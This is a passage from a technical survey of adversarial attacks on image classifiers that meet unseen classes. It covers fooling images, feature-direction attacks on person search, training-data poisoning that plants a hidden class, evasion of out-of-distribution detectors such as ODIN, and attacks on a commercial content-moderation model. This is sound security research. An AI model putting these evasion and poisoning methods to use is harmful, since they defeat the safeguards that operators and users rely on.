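All of these changes were between known classes, so this attack doesn't require an open world. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the weakness partly to the usual training loss, which doesn't encourage a network to use more features than it needs to predict the label. To test this, they added one pixel to each MNIST training image, whose position indicated the digit. An ordinary network made no errors on the training images, but when they removed the pixel from the test images, it misclassified 73.8% of them, though the digits were still legible. An incomplete class list should make the problem worse, because a network then needs fewer features to separate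 the classes it has.

Jacobsen and colleagues put no limit on the size of the change. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, point out that the attack can then be trivial, because an attacker can "change" an 8 without affecting the model's answer by substituting any other digit that the model already mislabels as an 8. They therefore looked for small changes to MNIST digits that would alter what people saw. Their program found the closest image of a different digit, after small shifts and rotations, and moved the original towards it. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results.

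When each pixel could change by up to 40% of its range, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit for 37% of the automatic edits and 88% of the handmade ones. The researchers gave these images to a network that was proven to keep its correct answer on 87% of test images under any change within this limit. The guarantee held, but it caused errors because the network kept the original label even when people saw a different digit. On the automatic edits, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the handmade ones, it agreed with people 12% of the time, which is close to the 10% expected from random guessing.

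Defences against ordinary attacks made this failure more common. When automatic edits had changed the label people gave an image, an undefended network's output matched the new label 51% of the time, while the outputs of five defended networks matched it 8% to 27% of the time. Three of the five were designed for other kinds of change or for smaller ones. The failure occurs because a network that gives the same answer everywhere within the budget ε of an image must misclassify any image of another class that lies within that distance.

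Tramèr and colleagues count a change only if the new image is still a digit. If a 3 becomes a letter or a scribble, it falls into what they call the "garbage class" and isn't counted. In an open world such changes should count, so their figures leave out those that an incomplete list of classes makes possible. The classifier in the three-class example misses the unseen class because it is perfectly robust to changes in the third number.

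The trade-off also appears outside images. *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms* (2026) trained networks on graph problems to give the same answer after edits that shouldn't matter. The networks learned this, but when an attached piece of graph did change the right answer, they responded in only 66% to 79% of cases, compared with 97.6% after ordinary training. A test that edited only the original part of the graph would have shown no loss of sensitivity. Unseen classes pose the same difficulty, because a designer can test for sensitivity only to changes that someone has thought of.

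### The familiarity hypothesis

One simple way to detect unfamiliar inputs is to reject any whose highest class score is low. *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) argues that this works mainly because unfamiliar objects lack features the network learned from the known classes, not because the network detects anything new in the image.

A network computes each class score as a weighted sum of learned features, many of which respond to patterns such as fur or a wheel. An object from an unseen class usually contains fewer of the learned patterns, so it activates fewer features and all its scores tend to be low. In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, images of those classes activated about ten features above a given level, while images of the other four classes activated about six.

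Dietterich and Guyer blurred the object in each picture and measured what changed, to find which features responded to the object rather than the background. Across 857 pictures of unseen classes, nearly all the variation in the detector's novelty scores came from features that respond to known objects and raise their class's score. The lowest top class score for any of these pictures was 7.5 points below the average for known objects, and weaker activity in these features accounted for 6.2 of those points.

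The hypothesis also predicts that hiding a familiar object should make it look novel. Blurring the known objects cut the detector's AUROC from 0.67 to 0.54, close to chance. More varied training should also help if the hypothesis is right, because it creates more features whose absence the detector can measure. Training on 80 extra CIFAR-100 classes raised AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886. This is good evidence for the hypothesis on image benchmarks, though the extra classes would probably have helped under some rival explanations too.

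An attacker can use the hypothesis to predict which unseen objects such a detector will miss. In the three-class example, the object at (0.1, 0, 5) has a top score of only 0.1, so the detector can reject it. The object at (2, 1, 3) has everything the classifier uses to identify class 1, plus something new, and its top score is 2, the same as a genuine member's. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) claims that real detectors that rely only on familiar features consistently miss anomalies whose new features the network captures poorly. An attacker may not need to alter the unseen object. Dietterich and Guyer note that a familiar object in the same picture will keep the top score high, so the new object goes undetected.

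They also predicted that attackers would find it easier to make an unseen object look familiar than to make a known object look novel. The first requires raising only one class's score, while the second requires bringing every score below the cutoff. Enevoldsen and colleagues later confirmed that raising a score is the easier of the two. This asymmetry applies to detectors that use the scores themselves. If the cutoff is instead on softmax probabilities, an attacker can make a cat look unfamiliar by raising the score for "dog", because the two labels then share the probability.

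### Starting from no class at all

An attacker who wants a known label doesn't have to start with an image of an object. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced fooling images, which look like static or abstract patterns to people but which networks label with near certainty. Such images can't occur in a strictly closed world, because every input there belongs to a known class.

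Their main method imitates evolution. It keeps the best image found so far for each class, picks one at random, alters it randomly, and runs the network on the result. If the new image gets a higher probability for any class than that class's current best, it replaces that image. Some runs started from random pixels, while others evolved small programs that draw regular patterns, which tend to be symmetric and repetitive.

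On MNIST, every run that evolved images from random pixels produced unrecognisable images for all ten digits within 50 generations, at 99.99% confidence or more. The same method worked less well on ImageNet, where median confidence was only 22% after 20,000 generations, although 45 of the 1,000 classes had an image above 99%. The regular patterns reached a median of 88% after 5,000 generations. They often contained a fragment of the target, such as red stitching on white for a baseball.

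Nguyen and colleagues' leading explanation, which is much the same as open space risk, is that the region a classifier assigns to a class can extend far beyond the training examples. In the three-class case, the input (10, 0, −50) is far from all the examples, yet class 1 gets a probability of 99.995%, and moving farther out raises that probability. A confidence cutoff helps little with such inputs. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) found that thresholding the softmax probabilities improves open-set recognition somewhat but doesn't solve the problem of fooling images.

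Images of dogs and cats were the hardest to evolve. ImageNet has many breeds, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest that an image with the features of one spaniel also raises the scores of the others, which keeps any single probability down. If so, a longer class list can make it harder to get the network to confidently assign a known class to an image that doesn't belong to it, at least near the classes the list adds. Their other explanation is that the network had seen more dogs and cats and so had learned them better.

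Some fooling images work on more than one network. About a fifth of those evolved on GoogLeNet got the same label from AlexNet. Even when the outputs of three networks were averaged, evolution still produced fooling images with above 90% confidence for 231 classes.

### Attacking a search that has no class to aim at

Some systems handle unseen classes without assigning them class labels. A person-search system, for example, ranks a database of pictures by their similarity to a picture of a pedestrian, who need not have appeared in the training data. The system compares features, the numbers a network computes just before its class scores. To make the search fail, an attacker has to push the true matches down the ranking.

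An attacker can treat the network as an ordinary classifier and push the query away from its most likely training class. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2018), in *Open Set Adversarial Examples*, argue that this is a poor guide because the person in the query isn't in the training set. Moving away from the most similar-looking training identity only approximates moving away from the query's own matches.

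The Opposite-Direction Feature Attack uses no class labels. It alters the query image so that its feature vector, originally f, points towards −f. The search measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors, so if the attack succeeds completely, a true match's similarity drops from 0.8 to −0.8, for example.

They tested it on Market-1501, which has pedestrian photographs of 751 people for training and 750 others for testing, and on CUB-200-2011, which has 100 bird species for training and 100 others for testing. For comparison, they attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, whose test classes all appear in training. The table gives the share of queries whose top result was correct or, for CIFAR-10, the classifier's accuracy. Lower numbers mean a stronger attack. Each budget is the largest change allowed to any pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255.

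| Attack | Market-1501, budget 8 | Market-1501, budget 16 | CUB-200-2011, budget 8 | CUB-200-2011, budget 16 | CIFAR-10, budget 8 | CIFAR-10, budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.56% | 88.56% | 44.53% | 44.53% | 93.14% | 93.14% |
| Away from the likeliest class, one step | 38.75% | 8.49% | 20.93% | 8.74% | 20.16% | 14.95% |
| Away from the likeliest class, many steps | 28.12% | 10.87% | 13.50% | 8.88% | 4.74% | 4.74% |
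| Towards the least likely class, many steps | 29.90% | 4.87% | 18.48% | 9.60% | 0.13% | 0.03% |
| Opposite-Direction Feature Attack | 11.02% | 0.68% | 7.95% | 1.81% | 1.81% | 0.06% |

On the two search tasks, the new attack is clearly the strongest at these budgets. At a budget of 2 it has no advantage. On CIFAR-10 it is weaker than the attack that aims at the least likely class, and at a budget of 4 it leaves accuracy at 27.58%, compared with 4.98% for the best alternative. It lowers the correct label's score without raising the score of any particular other label, so the correct label can keep the highest score for longer.

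Zheng and colleagues conclude that the attack is specific to open-set problems. They may be right, but the search tasks in their comparison differ in two ways. They have unseen classes, and they rank results by features, which are what this attack alters. Either difference could explain the result, and testing the attack on a search over people who were in the training set would help to separate the two. The attack's advantage over the one-step attack also depends on the network. Against a stronger person-search model, at a budget of 16, the new attack left 34.00% of top results correct, compared with 37.11% for the one-step attack.

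### Planting an unseen class during training

An attacker who can tamper with the training data may not have to alter anything after training. *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2026) describes an attack that adds pictures from an unlisted class to the training data and labels them as one of the known classes. The network learns to treat the hidden class as a variety of the known one. An access-control system trained this way could classify a particular kind of "foe" as a "friend".

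This attack works on ordinary pictures of the hidden class. It succeeds on a new picture of that class if the network gives the picture the label the attacker chose. In a backdoor attack, by contrast, the attacker trains the network to respond to a trigger, such as a small pattern, and then has to add the trigger to each input.

In the experiments, they removed one of CIFAR-10's ten classes from the list of classes and relabelled all its training images as one of the other nine. They trained a network for each of the 90 possible pairs of hidden class and chosen label. On average, 93.4% of new images from the hidden class got the chosen label. Accuracy on the nine remaining classes was 93.0%, compared with 93.5% for clean networks. On ten classes from TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs, the attack succeeded 77.2% of the time, and accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 74.0% for clean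 networks.

Some of that success would probably have occurred without the attack, since a network never trained on cats may well classify many of them as dogs. Each CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 training images, and the attack doubled that number for the target class, which someone inspecting the dataset might notice. But someone who receives only the finished network can't count its training images, and a test set containing only the official classes wouldn't reveal the problem.

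Yang and colleagues propose a way to find the hidden class in a finished network. They use 30 clean images per known class to estimate which internal features belong to each class. Then, from 64 random starting points, they search for an input that the network labels confidently even though its features match none of the known classes. If they find one, they flag the network and report the label it gave that input. On CIFAR-10 the method had an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.60 and 0.58 for two backdoor detectors, and on the TinyImageNet classes it had 0.77. With only ten clean networks in each test, the false-alarm rate is uncertain. The images from the search sometimes gave clues to the hidden class. When it was "airplane", many showed cross shapes like a body and wings.

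### Why alter the input at all?

An attacker who can submit any input may have no reason to perturb one. To get the label "frog", for example, they could submit a photograph of a frog. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* helps to explain when a perturbation would be useful, because it examines what real attackers have to preserve.

Many attackers have something to deliver. A spammer's image has to carry the advertisement, and malware has to do its damage. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get it past a program that looks for copyrighted video while keeping the fight watchable. An unrelated input, such as a photograph of a frog, is useless to all three. If what they deliver belongs to an unseen class, they need false familiarity, and they have to get it by altering what they deliver or how they present it.

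The streaming case also shows that attackers can use false novelty to evade detection, not only to deny service. The copyrighted match is the known item, and the pirate wants the program not to recognise it. Similarly, a group of people banned from a building want to get past cameras that check faces against a list. Guards also watch for suspicious behaviour, so each intruder needs a disguise that looks like a real, mostly uncovered face and matches nobody on the list.

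None of these attackers needs the change to be small. The pirate's viewers will put up with cropping or a large border. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* looked for a convincing case in which an attacker must make an undetectable change, and didn't find one. In some attacks, a budget ε has no meaning. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone with face recognition can show the camera anything, since nobody is watching. An attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over instead of making a small change to its appearance.

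An attacker can also choose a suitable input instead of perturbing one. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for unseen categories that resemble the training categories so closely that a classifier confidently confuses them. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (Chen, Xiao and Fang, 2026) treats such inputs, which occur even without an attacker, as a neglected failure of open-set systems. An attacker who can pick among many unseen objects can look for one that already gets the desired label, but an attacker who needs to get a particular object past the classifier has to alter it.

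## Experiments with attacks that start from unseen inputs

In 2019, Sehwag and colleagues tested how much an unseen starting point helps an attacker by keeping the network, attack and budget fixed and changing only the starting image. They define an out-of-distribution (OOD) adversarial example as an input from outside the training distribution, altered so that the classifier gives it a target label T. Any standard attack can produce one.

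### Eleven networks and six kinds of starting image

The attacks targeted 11 networks: three trained on MNIST digits, six on CIFAR-10 and two on ImageNet. The out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs for each network came from the other datasets, VOC12 (photographs of everyday objects), 10,000 photographs from the internet, and 10,000 images of Gaussian noise, in which every pixel value is random. The classes in the photographs did not overlap with those the network had learned.

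The attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps towards the target label and trims the total change whenever it exceeds the budget. For CIFAR-10 networks the budget was usually 8 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, a change that is hard to see.

All the attacks were targeted, because an unseen object such as a mushroom has no correct label for an untargeted attack to change. Sehwag and colleagues therefore measured the target success rate, the share of attacked images that receive the label the attacker chose. They usually picked the target at random from all labels except the network's original prediction. In a harder version, the target was the label to which the network assigned the lowest probability.

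The researchers kept the perturbation budget for noise inputs, even though noise has no content to preserve, to measure how close the successful inputs lie to ordinary noise. They note that removing the budget would only help the attacker.

On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, target success reached 100% from both known and unseen images, but the attacker did need to alter the unseen ones. Across unaltered MNIST digits, the network gave one class an average probability of 62% and another almost none, so an attacker targeting the second class had little chance of success. After the attack, the average probability of the target class was at least 99%, whichever class the attacker chose.

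### Defences that hold for known images

The starting point matters much more once the network has a defence. Sehwag and colleagues tested adversarially trained networks and certified ones. A certified network is trained with a method that comes with a way to prove, for a given image, that no change within the budget can alter the label. The table shows target success rates for budgets of 8 out of 255 on the CIFAR-10 model, 30% of the pixel range on the adversarially trained MNIST model and 10% on the certified one.

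| Starting images | CIFAR-10, adversarially trained, random target | Same model, least likely target | MNIST, adversarially trained, random target | MNIST, certified, random target | Same model, least likely target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 22.9% (known) | 5.1% (known) | 97.6% | 67.2% | 30.3% |
| MNIST | 5.1% | 0% | 1.5% (known) | 0.6% (known) | 0% (known) |
| ImageNet | 44.9% | 4.9% | 97.2% | 72.1% | 33.6% |
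| VOC12 | 54.9% | 11.3% | 99.3% | 68.7% | 29.9% |
| Internet photographs | 46.3% | 12.2% | 95.4% | 58.4% | 26.8% |
| Gaussian noise | 87.9% | 7.1% | 100% | 79.0% | 0% |

Starting from VOC12 photographs more than doubles an attacker's success rate against the CIFAR-10 model, and starting from noise nearly quadruples it. Against the certified MNIST model, starting from ImageNet pictures raises the success rate from 0.6% to 72.1%.

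Most of the advantage on CIFAR-10 disappears when the target is the least likely label. ImageNet pictures do no better than known images, and the success rate for noise drops from 87.9% to 7.1%. At this budget, the attacker can therefore push noise towards many labels, but not towards every label. When the budget is doubled to 16, every noise image reaches its least likely label, compared with 48.6% of known images.

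Two other comparisons are less informative. The certified CIFAR-10 network was trained with a budget of 2, but the attacks used a budget of 8, so its guarantee did not cover them. Noise raised their success rate from 15.1% to 29.1%. On ImageNet, the defence was adversarial logit pairing, a variant of adversarial training. Attacks on known images already succeeded against it 99.4% of the time, so unseen images could hardly raise the rate.

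### Why the protection doesn't carry over

Adversarial training looks for network weights that minimise

the average, over training examples (x, y), of the largest loss(x + δ, y) with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where δ is the attacker's change and y is the correct label. Only points within ε of a training image enter this formula. Test images from the same source resemble the training images, so they usually benefit too. The formula puts no direct constraint on the scores around a mushroom. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) gives the same reason for the limits of adversarial training, namely that the training includes no open-set samples.

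Certificates have the same limit. Each proof covers one image and its surroundings, and the published guarantee is about how often the proof succeeds on test digits. The 72.1% success rate of attacks that start from ImageNet pictures doesn't contradict that guarantee, because those pictures aren't digits.

A small experiment shows that training alone can cause this failure. In *HALO*, Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025) trained networks on points in a plane, with two regions for known classes and two for outliers. The regions were far enough apart that a perfectly robust solution existed. When only the known points were attacked during training, the network classified them correctly everywhere within the attack budget, but an attacker could still move some outliers to places where the network accepted them as known. Attacking only the outliers during training left the known points vulnerable.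 Only training on both kinds of attack protected both the known points and the outliers.

Low confidence is one likely reason that unseen inputs are often easier to attack than known ones. On unaltered images, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model had an average confidence of 0.93 for known images, about 0.75 for the three sets of photographs and 0.52 for noise. The attacks succeeded more often as confidence fell.

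With softmax over ten classes, a top probability of 93% means that the highest logit leads the next one by between 2.6 and 4.8. At 52%, the lead is between 0.1 and 2.3. Other things being equal, a smaller lead puts the decision boundary closer to the attacker's starting input. If several other labels share the remaining probability, several boundaries may be close.

But low confidence can't be the whole explanation. The adversarially trained MNIST model had an average confidence of 0.92 on noise, and attacks from noise still succeeded every time. Presumably its scores change quickly around noise, since it wasn't trained to keep them steady there, but Sehwag and colleagues didn't measure this.

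They did measure distances in another test, on networks whose only defence was feature squeezing, which simplifies images to expose attacks. Almost all the attacks on the MNIST network succeeded, but the average Euclidean distance between the starting image and the altered one was 5.67 for attacks starting from digits and 2.12 for those starting from CIFAR-10 pictures. The gap was much smaller for a CIFAR-10 network, where the average was 1.24 from known images and 1.00 from ImageNet pictures.

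### The MNIST exception

Attacks on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model worked poorly when they started from MNIST digits. They reached a random target 5.1% of the time, less than a quarter of the rate for known images, and 11.9% of the time with a larger budget of 16. Sehwag and colleagues speculate that the particular structure of digit images is the cause.

Two more specific explanations are possible, though the experiments don't test either. Most pixels in an MNIST image are black, so an attacker can only brighten them, which rules out many of the changes that would help the attack. The model was also more confident about digits than about photographs, with an average confidence of 0.81 on digits, so the digits may lie further from the decision boundaries.

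Whatever the cause, the exception depends on the defence. Attacks that started from images of digits succeeded 98.8% of the time on the ImageNet network whose defence had failed.

MNIST can also make later defences look better than they are. *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (2024) points out that some benchmarks included MNIST among the unfamiliar images used to test CIFAR-10 models, which raised the reported robustness. In Lyons Keenan and colleagues' tests, one earlier detector had an AUROC of 0.99 on attacked MNIST digits and only 0.60 on attacked CIFAR-100 images, which look much more like CIFAR-10.

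### Getting past a detector

The networks so far had to label every input, but Sehwag and colleagues also attacked two detectors that can reject an input when the network's confidence is too low. ODIN divides the logits by a large constant before applying softmax, and slightly alters each image to raise its top probability, which tends to rise more for known images. Confidence calibration trains the classifier to spread its probability evenly over the labels on artificial images near the class boundaries. Both detectors used a threshold that let 95% of known images through.

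| Starting images | ODIN, missed at budget 8 | Confidence calibration, missed at budget 8 | ODIN, missed at budget 16 | Confidence calibration, missed at budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.8% | 46.4% | 97.4% | 47.5% |
| VOC12 | 74.4% | 47.1% | 97.4% | 47.2% |
| Internet photographs | 81.6% | 42.5% | 98.7% | 45.4% |
| MNIST | 72.6% | 4.6% | 99.8% | 5.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 0% | 20.9% | 4.2% | 21.9% |

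Without an attack, ODIN caught more than 78% of the images from each source. The attack got past ODIN just by raising the probability of a random label, because ODIN accepts images that the network classifies with high confidence. ODIN's good result on noise depended on the particular network, since attacked noise got through almost every time on a different one.

Confidence calibration looks much stronger, since it missed at most 47.5%, but this may be due more to a weak attack than to a strong detector. The miss rate stayed well below 100% even when Sehwag and colleagues removed the limit on how much the attack could change an input. An attacker with no limit could replace the input with a genuine CIFAR-10 picture, which the detector accepts 95% of the time, so the attack must have got stuck before finding inputs that work. The researchers suspect that the network's gradients gave it too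 little information.

In one test, attacks that started from unseen inputs were clearly less successful. MagNet, a defence against adversarial examples, uses a network trained to reproduce known images and rejects inputs that the network reproduces badly. On an MNIST model, attacks from digits succeeded 32.3% of the time, while those from photographs and noise succeeded at most 1.2% of the time. The reproduction errors for the photographs and noise were about ten times the rejection threshold, too high for a small change to bring them below it. MagNet did not give this protection on CIFAR-10, where the known images are more varied, and attacks from internet photographs succeeded 97.3% of the time.

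### Content moderation and traffic signs

Sehwag and colleagues also tried two practical settings. In one, they attacked a commercial content-moderation model from Clarifai, which labels images "safe", "suggestive", "explicit", "gore" or "drugs". They started with 30 harmless images (digits, pictures of clothing and noise), all of which the model labelled "safe". Although they could see only the model's outputs, they got it to place every image in each of the other four classes, with an average confidence of 0.7. Someone who uploaded many such images could waste the time of the people who review flagged content.

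This test is about unusual inputs more than missing classes. "Safe" is a correct label for a handwritten digit, so the class list covers these images, though the training data probably contained few like them. An untargeted attack would also have made sense.

The traffic-sign test does involve unseen classes, since a shop logo isn't a traffic sign. Sehwag and colleagues printed altered logos and custom signs, and a classifier with 98.5% accuracy on real signs classified them as the traffic signs the researchers had chosen. The custom signs worked 95.2% of the time under varied physical conditions. Because the custom signs had no perturbation budget, this result shows that an attacker can make an object that the system misclassifies, but not how small a change would be enough.

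### Attacking the classifier and the detector together

Song, Sehwag and colleagues (2020), in *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning*, tested whether one input can get past a detector and also obtain a chosen label. Their attack minimises

λ × D(x) + loss(x, T)

where D is the detector's measure of how unfamiliar the input looks, T is the target label and λ sets the balance between the two goals. This is an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence it faces.

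They tested six detectors with a CIFAR-10 classifier and a budget of 8. Besides ODIN, these included the Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the known classes, and an autoencoder, which works much like MagNet. Deep-SVDD rejects images whose features fall outside a sphere around the training data. Network Agnostophobia and Outlier Exposure train the classifier to be unsure about a sample of outside images. The table shows results for ImageNet images. "Missed" is the share of unaltered images that pass as known, and "joint success" is the share of attacked images that pass as known and get the chosen label.

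| Detector | Missed, ordinary classifier | Joint success, ordinary classifier | Missed, adversarially trained classifier | Joint success, adversarially trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 24.7% | 100% | 72.8% | 20.0% |
| Network Agnostophobia | 22.2% | 97.1% | 58.6% | 39.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 7.3% | 87.1% | 46.0% | 41.0% |
| Autoencoder | 53.5% | 82.5% | 53.5% | 25.6% |
| Deep-SVDD | 58.6% | 99.5% | 58.6% | 41.5% |
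| Outlier Exposure | 31.1% | 100% | 68.6% | 32.5% |

With an ordinary classifier, the detectors barely hindered the attacker. Nearly every attacked picture that got past the detector also received the attacker's chosen label, so the two goals hardly conflicted. Attacks that started from noise were harder against some detectors, and the Mahalanobis detector and the autoencoder stopped all of them.

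Adversarial training of the classifier greatly reduced joint success, to between 20% and 42% for ImageNet pictures, even though this training is meant to protect known images. However, the four detectors that rely on the classifier became much worse at spotting unaltered pictures. Song and colleagues plotted the classifier's internal features and found that known and unfamiliar images were clearly separate in the ordinary network but overlapped heavily in the adversarially trained one.

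This trade-off matters because not every attacker needs a particular label. With ODIN and the adversarially trained classifier, 99.9% of unaltered noise images passed as known. When the attack tried to give them a chosen label, only 32.0% passed, and only 7.2% passed with that label. An attacker who would accept any known label therefore does better by leaving the noise unaltered. Similarly, most attacked MNIST digits (65.6%) got past ODIN, but only 3.6% also received the chosen label.

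The detectors were also unreliable without any attack. The Mahalanobis detector missed 7.3% of ImageNet pictures but 76.5% of internet photographs. Outlier Exposure missed none of the Gaussian noise inputs with one network design and 99.5% of them with another.

### What newer experiments have found

Detection remains unreliable. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ImageNet models with the same design but different training. No detector was best in every case. Detection improved with model accuracy up to a point, but got worse when advanced training methods raised accuracy further.

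Ordinary networks do no better under attack than they did in 2020. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) reports tests in which attackers only had to make unfamiliar images look familiar to a CIFAR-10 system, without obtaining any particular label. ODIN missed 99.98% of the attacked images at a budget of 8, and 93.2% at a budget of only 2. The best detector the paper proposes, which scores many noisy copies of each image, still missed 82% at a budget of 8.

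Adversarial training on known images still gives partial protection, but it weakens detection when there is no attack. Lyons Keenan and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 networks on unfamiliar images from CIFAR-100. The network trained with unattacked outliers fell from an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.002 under attack, meaning it rated nearly all the attacked images as more familiar than real CIFAR-10 images. The network trained on attacked known images started lower, at 0.72, but fell only to 0.59. Their own method, which also trains on attacked outliers, reached 0.68 under attack.

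In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) again started from noise. They altered it, with no limit on the change, until the network gave a chosen class a probability above 90%. This worked for nearly every class in 18 CIFAR-10 networks, many of them adversarially trained. They left out networks whose gradients would have made the search too slow. The method also worked on CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a caption. Real photographs typically score about 0.3 against a simple caption, but altered noise reached 0.6 and still looked like noise.

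Their explanation is that each class occupies far more of the input space than its real images do. In an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the images assigned to a class with high confidence varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while real images of a class varied in about 10 to 20. In a simplified model, each dimension a region lacks adds 1/6 to its expected squared distance from a random image. The 12 or so dimensions missing from the network's regions therefore add only about 2, while the roughly 3,050 missing from the real images add about 508. Among the 18 networks, the more robust ones had regions with fewer dimensions that were further from noise. This correlation fits the explanation but doesn't show that the number of dimensions causes the robustness.

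In the same measurements, Salvatore and colleagues found that real images of other classes were slightly closer than noise to the high-confidence region for "truck". This suggests that noise does not start unusually close to every class. Sehwag and colleagues may have found noise so effective because their attacks only had to cross a boundary, not reach 90% confidence.

The distances also suggest that the strongest defences have improved since 2019. For the networks whose regions had the fewest dimensions, the squared distance from noise was about 600, whereas a budget of 8 out of 255 per pixel allows at most 3,072 × (8/255)², or about 3. The measured distances are upper limits, since the search may have missed shorter routes. The 90% confidence threshold is also demanding for robust networks, which average 60% to 70% confidence on images they classify correctly. In a few classes of the most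 robust networks, the noise had turned into a recognisable horse, dog or deer by the time it passed the threshold, so the label was correct.

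## Why a classifier that must always answer is weaker than one that can abstain

Letting a classifier answer "don't know" can make a defence possible where there would otherwise be none. *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker who can beat any classifier that must choose a label. The same attacker rarely beats a simple classifier that can abstain, as long as the classes are well separated. The option to abstain doesn't make a classifier safe by itself, since Sehwag and colleagues' attacks often got past detectors.

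### Unlimited distance in a few directions

A deep network maps an input x to features F(x) and computes its class scores from them. "Non-Lipschitz" in the paper's title refers to networks in which a tiny change to the input can move the features very far. Balcan and colleagues study the extreme case, where the attacker can move F(x) any distance, but only within a random subspace that passes through F(x). If the subspace has one dimension, it is a line, and the attacker can pick any point on it. The attacker knows the classifier, the subspace and the correct label, but can't choose the subspace. The change to the input is small, so the correct label stays the same.

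They give an example of a function that behaves this way. Suppose all genuine inputs have whole-number coordinates, and the attacker can move an input by at most 1/4. Let

F(x) = x + (w · frac(x)) w

where frac(x) is the difference between x and the nearest whole-number point, and w is a long random vector. Genuine inputs have no fractional part, so F leaves them where they are. But if w is (100, 200), changing (1, 2) to (1.1, 2.2) sends the features to about (5,001, 10,002). Each whole-number point has its own w, so the attacker can move an input's features very far, but only in one direction.

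The model also fits some cases that don't involve images. A company that wants a good score in a public rating of employers might change its ratio of managers to associates by giving people new titles, without changing their pay or duties. It can set that ratio to any value, but it can't control how the rating formula uses it.

### Some class is always exposed

A classifier that can't abstain has to label every point in the feature space, including vast regions where no genuine input falls. Balcan and colleagues prove that this alone makes it vulnerable. Their result applies to any such classifier with two or more classes, however neatly the network separates them and whatever shape the boundaries have. For any small δ > 0, there is at least one class for which an attacker who moves along a random line from an example reaches a wrong label with probability at least 1/2 − δ. This holds for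 all but a fraction δ of that class's examples.

The proof compares volumes in feature space. Some ball around the origin, of radius s, contains at least 1 − δ of each class's examples. If a second ball with the same centre is large enough, shifting it by s leaves at least 1 − δ of its volume inside its old position. The classifier divides this larger ball among its classes, so at least one class, say "cat", holds half of it or less.

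A random point in the large ball has at least a 1/2 chance of getting a label other than "cat". If the features of a particular cat picture lie within s of the origin, moving the ball's centre to those features replaces at most a fraction δ of its volume, so the chance is still at least 1/2 − δ. A random point in the moved ball lies in a random direction from the cat's features, so with probability at least 1/2 − δ, a random direction leads to a point with a wrong label, and the attacker can move there.

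The argument proves slightly more than the theorem. At most one class can hold more than half of the large ball, so every other class is vulnerable to the same attack. With ten classes, at least one holds no more than a tenth of the ball, and the attacker succeeds against that class with probability at least 9/10 − δ. A designer can move the decision boundaries to protect one class, but only by giving it volume taken from the others.

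Linear classifiers do even worse. As the features move along a line, each class's score changes at a constant rate, so the class with the highest rate eventually wins in one direction and the class with the lowest rate eventually wins in the other. These are different classes on practically every line, so at least one of them is wrong and the attacker succeeds.

The proof depends on the direction being random. Suppose instead that the attacker can change only one feature, by any amount. Balcan and colleagues describe a case with three features in which one class sits at (1, 1, 1) and the other at (−1, −1, −1). A forced-choice classifier that picks the class matching most of the signs is safe from this attacker, because the two unchanged features still form a majority.

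The proof can also involve very large distances. With 512 features and δ set to 0.1, the large ball's radius must be about 90 times the small one's. Balcan and colleagues acknowledge that a real network limits how far the features can move. The theorem therefore doesn't show that attackers beat real forced-choice classifiers this often.

### How a simple rule stops the same attacker

The classifier that can abstain is a version of nearest neighbour. It finds the training example whose features are closest to the input's. If the distance is less than a threshold τ, it outputs that example's label, and otherwise it answers "don't know". To succeed, the attacker must bring the input's features within τ of a training example from a wrong class.

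This breaks the volume argument. Most of the large ball is now "don't know", so a random point in it almost never gets a wrong label. The bound that Balcan and colleagues prove on the attacker's chance of success against a given input is

m × (cτ / (r√(1 − n₃/n₂)))^(n₂ − n₃) + m × c₀^(n₂ − n₃)

Here m is the number of training examples, n₂ is the number of features, n₃ is the dimension of the attacker's subspace, and r is the distance from the input's features to the nearest training example of another class. The constants c and c₀ don't depend on the data, and c₀ lies between 0 and 1. The bound holds when τ is small compared with r√(1 − n₃/n₂).

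By moving within the subspace, the attacker can close only the part of the gap that lies in it. The part at right angles to the subspace remains, and its typical length is r√(1 − n₃/n₂), which explains the square root in the bound. With 512 features, an attacker who controls 100 random dimensions still falls short of the wrong-class example by about 0.9r. The bound's last term covers the small chance that the remaining gap is unusually short. The factor m appears because each training example of a wrong class is another possible target.

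For an attacker with a single line, the bound simplifies to

m × (τ/r)^(n₂ − 1)

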